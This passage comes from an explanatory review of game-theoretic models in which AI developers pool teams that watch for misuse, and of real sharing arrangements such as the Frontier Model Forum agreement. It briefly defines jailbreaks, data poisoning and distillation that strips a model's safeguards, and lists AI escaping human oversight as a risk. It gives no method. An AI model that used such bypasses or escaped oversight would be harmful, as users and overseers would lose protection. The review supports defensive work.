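Defenders who are pessimistic about ties would refuse this, because defender 1 would expect an attack on target 1, defender 2 would expect one on target 2, and both would expect to get 1. Once they share the same probabilities, both can see that the even split is far better.

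The numbers are extreme, and A and B would gain nothing from such a change, because they lose 4/3 in total whichever route is attacked. The gain is large when defenders have opposite preferences and neither likes the compromise. The gain also depends on what the probabilities mean. Both defenders do well over time if the attacker varies its choice. But if the attacker has fixed preferences that the defenders don't know, one defender gets 300 and the other 1 every time, and the defender getting 1 may want to leave once it finds out.

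To find improvements like this, the algorithm solves a linear program. It chooses a probability p(t) for an attack on each target t:

- maximise: the sum over all targets of p(t) times the defenders' total payoff from an attack on t
- subject to: every defender gets at least what it had after the first step, and the probabilities are not negative and add up to 1

The defenders then adjust coverage to produce these probabilities. Mutzari and colleagues proved that the defenders can get within m²·ε of any set of probabilities, where m is the number of targets, by changing the attacker's payoffs by less than 2mδ. The proof adds one target at a time. The new target draws almost every attack if it is slightly more attractive than the earlier ones, and almost none if it is slightly less attractive. Since ω is smooth, some payoff in between gives the desired probability. The third axiom keeps the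 odds among the earlier targets the same as the new target's payoff changes.

The result is in the approximate alpha-core, with slack of the same form, k₁·δ + k₂·ε, but different constants. No arrangement could give every member of the grand coalition substantially more, since that would increase the sum that the linear program maximised. Smaller groups have no reason to leave, because every member gets at least roughly what it had after the first step.

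The linear program doesn't determine how the defenders share the gain. In the example with payoffs of 300, the total is 301 whenever the attacker avoids target 3. The program could therefore return probabilities that give defender 1 an average of 299 and defender 2 only 2. Defender 2 could not do better by leaving, because defender 1 would then guard target 1 full-time. The arrangement is stable, but real organisations might well refuse it.

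### What the guarantee is worth

A guarantee of ζ + bη is useful only if b is not too large. Mutzari and colleagues give the formula:

- b = 2·(1 + (1 + K·√m)·S)

S is the sum, over all targets, of the defender's payoff if an attack on that target fails, with payoffs scaled so that none is negative. K measures how fast attack probabilities can change as the attacker's payoffs change. The formula adds up the effects of errors in the defender's own payoffs, in the behaviour function and in the attacker's payoffs. The effect of errors in the attacker's payoffs is the largest of the three when the attacker chooses precisely, because K is then large.

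They illustrate the guarantee with a defender who has one resource and two targets. The attacker gets 1 for attacking either target if it is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded. The defender gets 3 for stopping an attack on the first target and 2 for failing, but 1 and 0 on the second, so it prefers an attack on the first. It covers the first target with probability 0.49 and the second with probability 0.51. For δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, they calculate a slack of 0.265 and state that the solution is 0.01-robust with slack 0.665.

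This second figure is wrong. Take their own example of a behaviour function, softmax with λ = 250, and suppose the attacker's payoffs are 0.01 lower than assumed on the first target and 0.01 higher on the second. The results are:

| | Attacker's payoff from first target | Attacker's payoff from second target | Probability of an attack on first target | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
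| Assumed game | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.993 | 2.48 |
| True game, same coverage | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.50 |
| True game, best coverage | 0.514 | 0.486 | 0.999 | 2.47 |

The defender can gain about 0.97 by changing its coverage, well above 0.665. The gain can be this large even if the model doesn't allow negative payoffs. The errors here make a failed attack on the first target worth −0.01 to the attacker, and keeping that payoff at 0 would reduce the gain to about 0.44. But softmax depends only on differences between payoffs, so adding 0.01 to all the attacker's assumed payoffs wouldn't change its behaviour. The same errors would then produce no negative payoffs, and the gain would again be 0.97.

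The mistake is in the example, not the theorem. A slack of 0.665 implies that b is 40, but the paper's formula gives about 1,400. That raises the slack to about 14, which guarantees nothing because the defender's payoffs only range from 0 to 3. The conference version by Mutzari and colleagues has the same theorem but leaves out this example.

Mutzari and colleagues do not calculate how b changes with δ, but this is easy to do for softmax. As Nair proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025), K is λ/2 and no smaller value would work in every case. Since λ has to be at least ln(1/ε)/δ, the main part of b is at least √m·S·ln(1/ε)/δ. It grows as 1/δ, so an attacker who chooses more precisely makes the arrangement more sensitive to errors. Writing M for √m·S·ln(1/ε), the total guaranteed slack is approximately:

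- k₁·δ + k₂·ε + M·η/δ

A small δ makes the first term small but the last one large. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at δ = √(M·η/k₁), and it then comes to 2·√(k₁·M·η). The defenders can make ε small at little cost, because M contains only its logarithm. Even for the most favourable steepness, therefore, the guaranteed slack shrinks only about as fast as the square root of the error. For the example with two targets, the best guarantees are:

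| Error η in the payoffs | Most favourable λ | Guaranteed slack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 1.2 |
| 0.0001 | 120 | 0.15 |
| 0.000001 | 1,400 | 0.017 |

Estimating the attacker's payoffs a hundred times more accurately improves the guarantee only about eightfold. No developer could estimate to four decimal places what a successful scam is worth to a criminal, so the theorem on its own offers little practical assurance.

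### A wider margin

The guarantee is weak because b has to work for every possible coverage, including those where targets are tied and a small error matters most. The first step of the construction avoids ties, so defenders can protect themselves by widening the gap. If each attacker payoff is off by at most η, the difference between two of them is off by at most 2η. A target that seems more than δ + 2η worse than the best is therefore actually more than δ worse, and the attacker will rarely pick it. If defenders run the construction with δ + 2η in place of δ, the slack grows in proportion to η and does not depend on b.

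In the two-target example, this means covering the targets at 0.48 and 0.52 instead of 0.49 and 0.51. If the attacker's payoffs are off by up to 0.01, the real gap is still at least 0.02, twice δ. The defender can then gain at most about 0.28 by changing its coverage, for any attacker behaviour function that meets the condition with δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. For softmax with λ = 250, it can gain only about 0.015. Changing each coverage by 0.01 thus gives a much better guarantee than the incorrect 0.665.

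Work on single leaders supports this approach. Gan and colleagues (2023) let the follower choose any response within δ of its best and assume it picks the one worst for the leader. They use a number Δ to measure how easily the leader can influence the follower. For each response, the leader has a strategy that makes it at least Δ better for the follower than any other. If the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is less than Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with facing a follower who responds perfectly and breaks ties in the leader's favour.

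The proof uses the same idea of a margin. The leader starts from its best strategy against a perfect follower and mixes in a share δ/Δ of the strategy that makes the desired response better than the others by Δ. The desired response is then better by at least δ, so no other response is within δ of the follower's best. In the example with two targets, the defender can guard one target full-time and leave the other open, so Δ is 1 and the largest possible loss is δ on the scale from 0 to 1.

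A wider margin does not help with the pooling algorithm's linear program, which may by design make several targets almost equally attractive to the attacker. In the earlier example, the two defenders with payoffs of 300 expect attacks to split evenly between targets 1 and 2. But suppose target 1 is really worth 0.01 more to the attacker than they thought, and target 2 is worth 0.01 less. When λ is 460, which is steep enough for δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, nearly every attack then lands on target 1. Defender 1 gets about 1 instead of 150.5, but could secure about 2 by leaving the coalition and guarding target 1 full-time.

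Defenders who mainly want to prevent departures could therefore stop after the first step and widen the margin. They might miss an arrangement they would all prefer, as the defenders in this example would if they settled for 2 each. But if they later found one, they could adopt it together without anyone leaving the pool.

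## 2022 onward: When the core is empty

The pools described so far are stable only if the defenders left behind act together against anyone who leaves. The gamma-core instead assumes that when a group leaves, each remaining defender acts alone. The departure succeeds if every member of the group gains no matter what the others do. In the 2022 paper, Mutzari and colleagues gave a game with four defenders in which no arrangement is stable in this sense.

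### Two pairs with opposite fears

Each of the four developers has one team. There are six misuse routes, each worth 1 to the attacker if unguarded and 0 if guarded. To make the example easier to follow, call three of them fraud routes and the other three cyber routes. The developers' payoffs are:

| | Attack on a fraud route fails | Attack on a fraud route succeeds | Attack on a cyber route fails | Attack on a cyber route succeeds |
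|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Developers 3 and 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Every developer wants every attack to fail, but cares five times as much about which route the attack takes. Developers 1 and 2 prefer a cyber route, and developers 3 and 4 prefer a fraud route.

Suppose developers 1 and 2 leave together and pool their two teams across the three fraud routes, covering each at 0.667. To make the attacker return to fraud, 3 and 4 would have to cover each of the three cyber routes at 0.667 or better. They also have two teams, but they now randomise their assignments independently, so they can cover all three routes at no more than 0.618. At least one cyber route is then worth 0.382 or more to the attacker, while each fraud route is worth 0.333. The attacker therefore chooses a cyber route, and 1 and 2 get at least 5 each.

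This falls a little if the attacker sometimes makes mistakes. Mutzari and colleagues assume that the attacker picks a route with probability below 1/15 if it is worth about 0.024 less than the best one. The three fraud routes together then attract less than a fifth of attacks, so developers 1 and 2 each still get at least 4/5 of 5, which is 4. By symmetry, developers 3 and 4 can also secure 4 each if they leave and 1 and 2 act separately.

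No arrangement can give all four developers 4. Let p be the probability that the attack lands on a fraud route. Even if every attack fails, the payoffs are:

- developers 1 and 2: 6 − 5p each
- developers 3 and 4: 1 + 5p each

The two expressions add up to 7, so one pair always gets 3.5 or less per member. That pair can do better by leaving, so the gamma-core is empty.

This is a strong result because nothing that 3 and 4 could do separately would stop the departure. Some versions of the gamma-core, by contrast, require those left behind to choose their best individual responses, or to reach an equilibrium with the leavers. Mutzari and colleagues add that a similar example works in their 2021 model, where the attacker makes no mistakes.

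### What changes if the others stay together

The departure pays only because separate teams overlap. If 3 and 4 keep pooling after 1 and 2 leave, they can match the leavers' coverage exactly. For an attacker who almost always picks the best route and splits its attacks evenly between equally good ones, the results are:

| After 1 and 2 leave | Coverage of each fraud route | Coverage of each cyber route | Where the attack lands | Payoff to 1 and 2 | Payoff to 3 and 4 |
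|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 act separately | 0.667 | 0.618 | Cyber routes | 5.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 and 4 stay together | 0.667 | 0.667 | Fraud or cyber, equally often | 3.17 | 3.17 |

All four developers would also get 3.17 in a grand coalition that covered every route at 0.667 and divided the attacks evenly. Developers 1 and 2 therefore gain nothing by leaving if 3 and 4 stay together.

Other groups can't gain either. A group with members from both pairs would have to give each side more than 3.17, but one member from each pair can get at most 6.33 in total at this coverage. A developer that leaves on its own can end up with only 1/3, because the other three can guard the cyber routes full-time and leave it to protect the fraud routes by itself. The even split is therefore in the alpha-core. The general theorem guarantees that, up to a small slack, the alpha-core is never empty.

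In this game, developers 3 and 4 can retaliate without hurting themselves. They would want to guard the cyber routes anyway, and staying together raises their payoff from 0.62 to 3.17. The gamma-core assumes that two developers with identical interests would stop cooperating just when cooperation matters most to them, which is hard to accept here.

### How large the shortfall is

An empty core matters little if the gains from leaving are tiny. The paper does not report these gains, but they can be calculated from its payoffs. A pair that leaves secures 4 per member, and no arrangement gives all four developers more than 3.5. Some pair can therefore always gain at least 0.5 per member by leaving, so the approximate gamma-core is also empty for any slack ζ below 0.5.

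The true shortfall is larger, because the 3.5 figure is based on four teams stopping every attack on six routes. If the teams cover the routes evenly, a third of attacks succeed and the best equal payoff is 3.17, about 0.83 short of 4. If the attacker hardly ever makes mistakes, each member of a departing pair secures almost 5, and the shortfall grows to about 1.83. Most results in earlier sections allow a slack that shrinks as the attacker becomes more precise, but here the shortfall grows.

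The proof depends on the attacker noticing the difference between 0.382 and 0.333, about 0.049. A less precise attacker that treated routes this close as equally good would divide its attacks evenly between fraud and cyber. Developers 1 and 2 would then get about 3.14 by leaving, slightly less than by staying, and the counterexample would no longer hold.

But a noisy attacker can still respond to small differences. Under softmax with λ = 10, the attacker makes far too many mistakes for the proof to apply, but it still attacks cyber routes about 61 percent of the time if 3 and 4 each respond as well as they can on their own. The leavers would then get about 3.7 each, roughly 0.5 more than in the pool, so noise beyond the proof's limit does not by itself make the pool stable.

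The payoffs in the example are extreme, since few developers would care five times as much about where an attack lands as about whether it works. If the 5 is replaced with L and the attacker is precise, the pool gives each developer L/2 + 0.667. If developers 3 and 4 respond to a departure by leaving a cyber route open, the leavers get only L, so they are certain to gain only if L is above 4/3. But that would be a bad choice for 3 and 4. If they instead defend themselves separately as well as they can, the leavers get L + 0.618 and gain whenever L is above about 0.1. Even a mild disagreement about where attacks should land can therefore break up a pool if those left behind stop coordinating.

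### Whether money would help

The developers in this game cannot pay one another. The original definition of the core allowed such payments, and Aumann (1961) set out the theory for games without them in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*. Real companies can pay each other, which raises the question of whether payments would make the four-developer pool stable.

Suppose payoffs are in money and the developers can divide the total however they like. Each coalition then has a single value, the total its members can secure by leaving. A theorem that Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley proved independently in the 1960s gives an exact test for whether the core is empty. Chander (2010), in *Cores of games with positive externalities*, states it in terms of balanced collections. A collection of coalitions is balanced if each coalition can have a weight between 0 and 1 such that,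 for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if:

- for every balanced collection, the sum of each coalition's weight times its value is at most the value of the grand coalition

The weights can be read as shares of time. If the players could produce more in total by dividing their time among smaller coalitions than the grand coalition is worth, no division of the grand coalition's value could satisfy them all. The majority game fails this test when each pair has a weight of 1/2, because the weighted sum is 1.5 and the prize is 1.

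The four-developer game fails the test more simply. The two pairs have no members in common, so each can have a weight of 1. Each pair can claim 8, for a total of 16, but the grand coalition has at most 14 to divide. Payments among the four can't fix this because they don't increase the total. A payment could compensate developers 1 and 2 if all the attacks landed on fraud routes, but dividing the attacks evenly already achieves the same balance.

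The claims of two separate pairs can add up to more than the grand coalition can achieve, even though the grand coalition could copy what the pairs do. This happens because each pair's claim assumes that the other pair splits up. Both claims cannot come true at once, but a pair will leave if its members believe their own claim.

The least core is one of two common ways to measure how far such a game is from having a core. It contains the divisions that minimise the largest shortfall of any coalition. If each developer gets 3.5, each pair gets 7, which is 1 less than its claim, or 0.5 per member. No other division reduces the shortfall for both pairs.

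The other measure is the cost of stability, which *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defined as the smallest outside payment that would make the grand coalition stable. An outside party offers the money only if everyone stays, and the members divide it along with their own gains. For the majority game the cost of stability is 0.5, because the players require 1.5 in total and the prize is 1.

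Bachrach and colleagues also proved a simple lower bound. Divide the players into separate coalitions in any way and add up the coalitions' values. The subsidy must at least cover the difference between that sum and the value of the grand coalition, because otherwise at least one of the coalitions would receive less than it could get by leaving. For the two pairs, the bound is 16 − 14 = 2. The table applies the same calculation to the more realistic cases:

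| Case | What each developer secures by leaving as a pair | Best equal payoff in the pool | Shortfall per developer | Smallest possible subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who makes mistakes, every attack fails | 4 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Attacker who makes mistakes, level coverage | 4 | 3.17 | 0.83 | 3.33 |
| Precise attacker, level coverage | 5 | 3.17 | 1.83 | 7.33 |

In each row the subsidy is four times the shortfall per developer. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026) proves that this kind of relationship holds exactly in one class of cost-sharing games, where the smallest subsidy equals the number of players times the smallest slack per player. A funder can thus compare the cost of stabilising a pool with the temptation to leave that its members would have to resist without the subsidy.

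A government might be willing to pay, since much of the harm from misuse falls on people other than the developers. But in the last row the subsidy is more than half of the 12.67 that the pool produces. The government would also be paying developers not to act on a possibly mistaken belief that their former partners would stop working together.

### Would anyone retaliate?

Mutzari and colleagues concede at the end of their 2021 paper that revenge may not be a credible threat, so they suggest studying the gamma-core.

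Retaliation can hurt the retaliator as much as its target, as in the earlier case where A could keep B in the pool only by threatening to triple its own expected loss. Repeating the game doesn't necessarily make such a threat credible. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argued that threats to punish may be implausible when the punishment also hurts the punisher, because the players can renegotiate after someone breaks the agreement. Once B had left, both developers would prefer a new deal to the punishment.

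The alpha-core also rules out very little. In Chander's example, two competing firms can each push the other's profit down to zero, so every division of their largest joint profit is in the alpha-core as long as neither firm makes a loss. The earlier split of 299 and 2 between two defenders is stable for much the same reason. Chander describes the alpha assumption as war on the group that leaves and prefers to assume only that the others stop cooperating with it. The 2010 paper also quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who expected each side in a conflict to weigh the harm it could do to the other against what it would lose by doing so.

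There are still reasons to keep the alpha assumption. It measures what a departing group can be sure of getting, which is what a cautious developer needs to know when it cannot predict how its former partners will act. Finus and Rundshagen (2003), in *A Non-cooperative Foundation of Core-Stability in Positive Externality NTU-Coalition Games*, showed that it can also be derived from individual choices. They constructed a coalition-formation game in which the outcomes that no group can improve on by changing its members' choices are the same as the coalitions that are stable under the alpha assumption. However, their result is for games where outsiders benefit when others cooperate, and in the four-developer game cooperation harms outsiders.

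Long relationships also help. Ali and Liu, in *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games*, found that sufficiently patient players who can see everything the others do can sustain any feasible division that gives each player more than the others could hold it down to. A division of 3.17 each easily qualifies, since the others can hold a single developer down to 1/3. But if players can pay one another in secret, they can sustain only payoffs in the beta-core, a relative of the alpha-core in which the leavers choose their strategy after seeing how the others will respond. AI developers may be patient, but they cannot see everything the others do, and one that quietly reduced its monitoring of a shared route might go unnoticed for months.

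### When splitting up makes sense

The gamma assumption needs a defence too. Why would defenders who have just lost a partner also stop working with each other? Chander (2003), in *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation*, answers with an example of three identical countries that pollute a shared environment. Their payoffs depend on who cooperates:

| Who cooperates | Payoff to each cooperating country | Payoff to each other country |
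|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/3 | – |
| Two of them | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| None | – | 0 |

If one country leaves and the other two continue to cut pollution together, the leaver gets 3/8 instead of 1/3, so it gains by leaving. If the other two stop cooperating, everyone gets 0. The two would lose 1/8 each by stopping, but their threat to do so can still be credible, because all three would then have a reason to negotiate again and the full agreement would give the two 1/3 each. If they expect it to form one period later, stopping is better for them as long as a payoff next period is worth more than 3/8 of the same payoff today. A country that understands this has no reason to leave.

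The argument works because the country that left benefits from cooperation among the remaining countries, so ending that cooperation removes the reward for leaving. In the four-developer game, however, cooperation between developers 3 and 4 hurts 1 and 2 by sending more attacks to the fraud routes. If 3 and 4 split up, they would reward 1 and 2 for leaving. Chander notes that the corresponding assumption in games of this type is that those left behind stay together and choose their best joint response. Under that assumption, 1 and 2 would gain nothing by leaving, and the even split would be stable.

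The counterexample is therefore stronger evidence that coordination can break down than that sensible defenders would allow it to. It would apply to developers that can cooperate only through one central body that collapses when some members leave. It is less relevant where two developers could keep working together without the others.

Some developers that left the pool would benefit if the others kept cooperating, as in Chander's example. If all developers feared the same routes to the same degree, one that left would still benefit from the pool's coverage. In these models, however, it has no reason to leave, because its number of teams is fixed and drawing separately only wastes some of their time. In practice, a developer can save money by employing fewer investigators, so it might leave and rely on the others. Splitting up the rest of the pool in response could then deter departures,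 but it would leave everyone's routes less well guarded until the pool re-formed.

### Milder sanctions

For AI developers, the harsher forms of retaliation would mean steering misuse towards a former partner. If B left, A could concentrate its team on the routes it fears and deliberately leave influence operations open because B fears them most. The public would bear much of the resulting harm, and A would struggle to explain to a regulator or its own staff why it had chosen to let an influence operation succeed.

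Ordinary self-defence can divert attacks in the same way without that intention. Developers 3 and 4 deter a departure just by continuing to guard the cyber routes together. A pool that relies on this response is more credible than one that needs its members to weaken a defence out of spite, although the alpha-core does not distinguish between them.

Another option is to exclude a departing developer from shared information, such as warnings about new attack methods or accounts that other members have banned. The remaining members would lose little except the information they used to receive in return. In the model, exclusion is a fixed loss for any developer that leaves, and the arrangement becomes stable if that loss is at least as large as the gain from leaving. For the four developers with level coverage, the loss must be at least 0.83 each, or 1.83 if the attacker is precise. Exclusion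 has the same effect as a subsidy for staying, but it needs no funding from outside the pool.

Exclusion is a weaker penalty for a group than for a single developer, because members who leave together can still share information with one another. It can also harm the public, since a developer that doesn't receive a warning may fail to stop an attack on its users. Members might therefore share the most serious warnings with all developers, including those outside the coalition. This would protect the public better but give members less reason to stay.

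## 2023 to 2026: What AI developers have pooled

Cutting off a developer that leaves a pool penalises it only if the members share something it would miss. AI developers mainly share warnings, through the Frontier Model Forum. Some have also tested each other's models or given outside security teams access to powerful models. There is no public record of a developer lending its misuse investigators to a competitor.

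### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In the joint announcement, which Anthropic published as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), they promised to use their technical and operational expertise to improve safety tests and build a public library of solutions. They also invited other developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to join, and Amazon and Meta later did.

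The founders wanted the Forum to set up secure ways of sharing information about risks, but it took them until March 2025 to agree on one. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff spent a year working with the members' experts and lawyers on what firms could share and what legal protection they needed. All the members signed. Sharing is voluntary, only members take part, and the agreement covers three categories:

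- Vulnerabilities: flaws that let someone bypass a model's safeguards or corrupt the model. Examples are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in its training data).
- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they work and what technical traces they leave.
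- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement's main purpose is to manage risks to national security and public safety, especially from advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Much everyday misuse seems to fall outside that purpose. A member can report a new jailbreak whatever the attacker wanted it for, but it is less clear that the agreement covers a fraudster who uses an ordinary account to write persuasive emails, since the fraudster may not exploit any flaw or gain unauthorised access.

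The Forum tried out the idea with a few briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published its threat reports, the Forum helped them notify researchers at other member companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) lists some of what members exchanged in the first year, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. This goes further than sharing warnings, because it gives members materials that each would otherwise have had to make for itself.

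The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, testing models, detecting misuse and preparing for incidents. All of them concern safety or security, so a member may not use a competitor's warning to improve its products in other ways. The Forum kept the scope narrow because it expects firms to keep taking part only if what they receive is useful. It also warned that firms will share less if they fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum told a workshop that month that it stays out of mandatory incident reporting to governments, and these fears may be why.

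Neither the February update nor the May brief gives figures on use, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members have exchanged, whether some contribute much more than others, or how many attacks the warnings helped to stop. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and credits the sharing with concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no example of a warning from one member that led another to stop an attacker. Such cases may have occurred and gone unpublished, since the details could help attackers, but their absence makes the benefit of membership hard to judge from outside.

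The Frontier Model Forum allocated more than $10 million through a partnership with the AI Safety Fund, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). The money supported new research and safety tests, including one on virology, but did not pay for monitoring teams.

Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that policymakers should strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Many developers also have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what firms may share with one another under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that firms volunteer to the government. The members had been sharing information for more than a year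 by then, so their agreement had evidently not settled every legal question.

### Joint tests, shared tools and public statements

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of an exercise in which each had its own staff test the other's models for safety problems. They gave each other access to models and shared their findings. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out that the exercise covered only publicly released models. Tests on unreleased models would be more useful against misuse, because a developer could fix a flaw before any attacker could exploit it. ICLE cites an argument that antitrust concerns may hold back joint work on unreleased systems. Commercial secrecy is at least as likely a reason, since an unreleased model can reveal a lot about a company's plans.

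Anthropic's Project Glasswing shares a tool. Meserole described it, along with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, as a way to help trusted security practitioners find and fix software flaws more quickly. This can protect people even against attackers whose models nobody monitors, because a fixed flaw is no longer useful to an attacker with any model. In the game, it makes a successful attack less valuable instead of raising coverage.

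Finding flaws has been easier than getting them fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That is a fix rate of about 4 percent. The rate could rise as maintainers work through the reports, but it suggests that people who can repair software are now the scarce resource, and access to a better model only partly replaces them.

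Developers have a common interest in stopping distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs. Meserole told the subcommittee that distillation can copy a model's capabilities without its safeguards. A copier could spread its queries over many accounts at several companies, so developers might detect more distillation by comparing records. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate statements on the problem in February 2026, and news reports in April said the three had begun working together against it.

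In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* on a proposal in Congress for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on these attacks. The bill would also bring companies together to discuss cyber defence.

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 technology and security companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter warning that little time was left to prepare before AI-enabled cyberattacks put hospitals, water supplies and other public services at severe risk. *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing* (Coker, 2026) lists the steps they asked different groups to take. For example, they asked governments to give public services access to defensive AI, and frontier developers to provide responsible access to their models and help organisations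 use them. None of the listed steps comes with a sum of money, a number of staff or a deadline.

Other efforts in 2026 had wider membership or government backing:

- Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July and pledged to build and share open tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).
- The White House launched a clearinghouse through which government and companies can use AI to find and patch software flaws, as reported in Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.
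- ProMarket describes plans for an information sharing and analysis centre that would pass on threats to AI security across critical infrastructure sectors.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, as OpenAI confirmed in September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027 and have modelled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

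The table compares the main arrangements among developers.

| Arrangement | Participants | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement, since March 2025 | Six developers | Findings, some test data and guidance |
| Joint evaluation, August 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Access to released models, findings |
| Project Glasswing, 2026 | Anthropic and outside security teams | A tool for finding flaws |
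| Open letter, August 2026 | More than 100 companies | A public statement |
| Standards body, planned for early 2027 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Nothing yet |

Staff have worked on common problems, particularly in the joint evaluation, but there is no sign that any developer has put its staff under joint direction.

### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An exchange of jailbreaks would probably be legal, since it need not affect prices or what the companies sell. But a company cannot be certain in advance, and if it is wrong, private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. As Lawfare argued in March 2026, even the perception that the authorities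 might act can deter cautious companies.

Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024, three months before the Forum announced its agreement. According to American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*, the two agencies opened a public inquiry into possible new guidance in February 2026. In the meantime, they advised companies to consult the statutes and case law.

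The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats, and help one another respond to them, without breaching antitrust law. Lawfare described this exemption as in place in March 2026 and suggested it as a model for AI safety. But Congress gave the act an expiry date, and let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it for a limited time.

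Even when the act is in force, it covers only threats to computer systems. It could protect developers who share details of malware or a break-in, but persuading a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, or using one to write propaganda, is not obviously an attack on a computer system.

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would give broader protection. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), the Office of Senator Jim Banks presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, although its scope is wider. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored it in the House, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Schnabel and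 Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that the bill would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security risks.

The bill would create two exemptions. The first would let companies exchange information or assistance to deal with certain AI security risks. Assistance includes personnel, software, hardware and data, so the exemption could cover developers who lend each other monitoring teams, as the members of a pool do in the models. The second would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first notify the Justice Department in writing.

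Both exemptions apply only to listed risks. These include:

- theft, distillation or use of AI by certain foreign states in ways that significantly threaten national security
- substantial help with biological, chemical, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that escapes human oversight, or that improves itself in a way likely to cause one of the other harms

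Ordinary fraud is not on the list. An influence operation would probably qualify only if one of the listed states was behind it and it seriously threatened national security. Developers could therefore use the exemption to pool defences against some kinds of misuse, but would have to rely on general antitrust law for others.

A company that relied on the bill would also have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct served another purpose. This could be difficult for distillation, because stopping it protects a developer's revenue as well as national security. A company that received help would need internal controls to limit the use of that help for other purposes. A court could still stop companies that met these conditions if the government showed that their cooperation was likely to increase the risks overall.

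The exemption for sharing also does not permit boycotts, which might matter to a pool that tried to discourage departures by cutting former members off from shared warnings. A company that lost access could argue that its competitors were boycotting it, particularly if it still faced the same attackers. The pool's policy would be easier to defend if it shared only with companies that contributed information and followed the rules on its use, and applied that condition to everyone.

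### The dispute over slowing down

By autumn 2026, much of the argument about antitrust concerned cooperation to slow AI development rather than to pool misuse defences. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said safety work need not wait for one.

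A joint slowdown is much riskier under antitrust law than an exchange of warnings, because it limits what competitors offer their customers. The suit therefore has little bearing on whether developers may share details of jailbreaks or banned accounts, though it may make their lawyers more cautious about any meeting between competitors.

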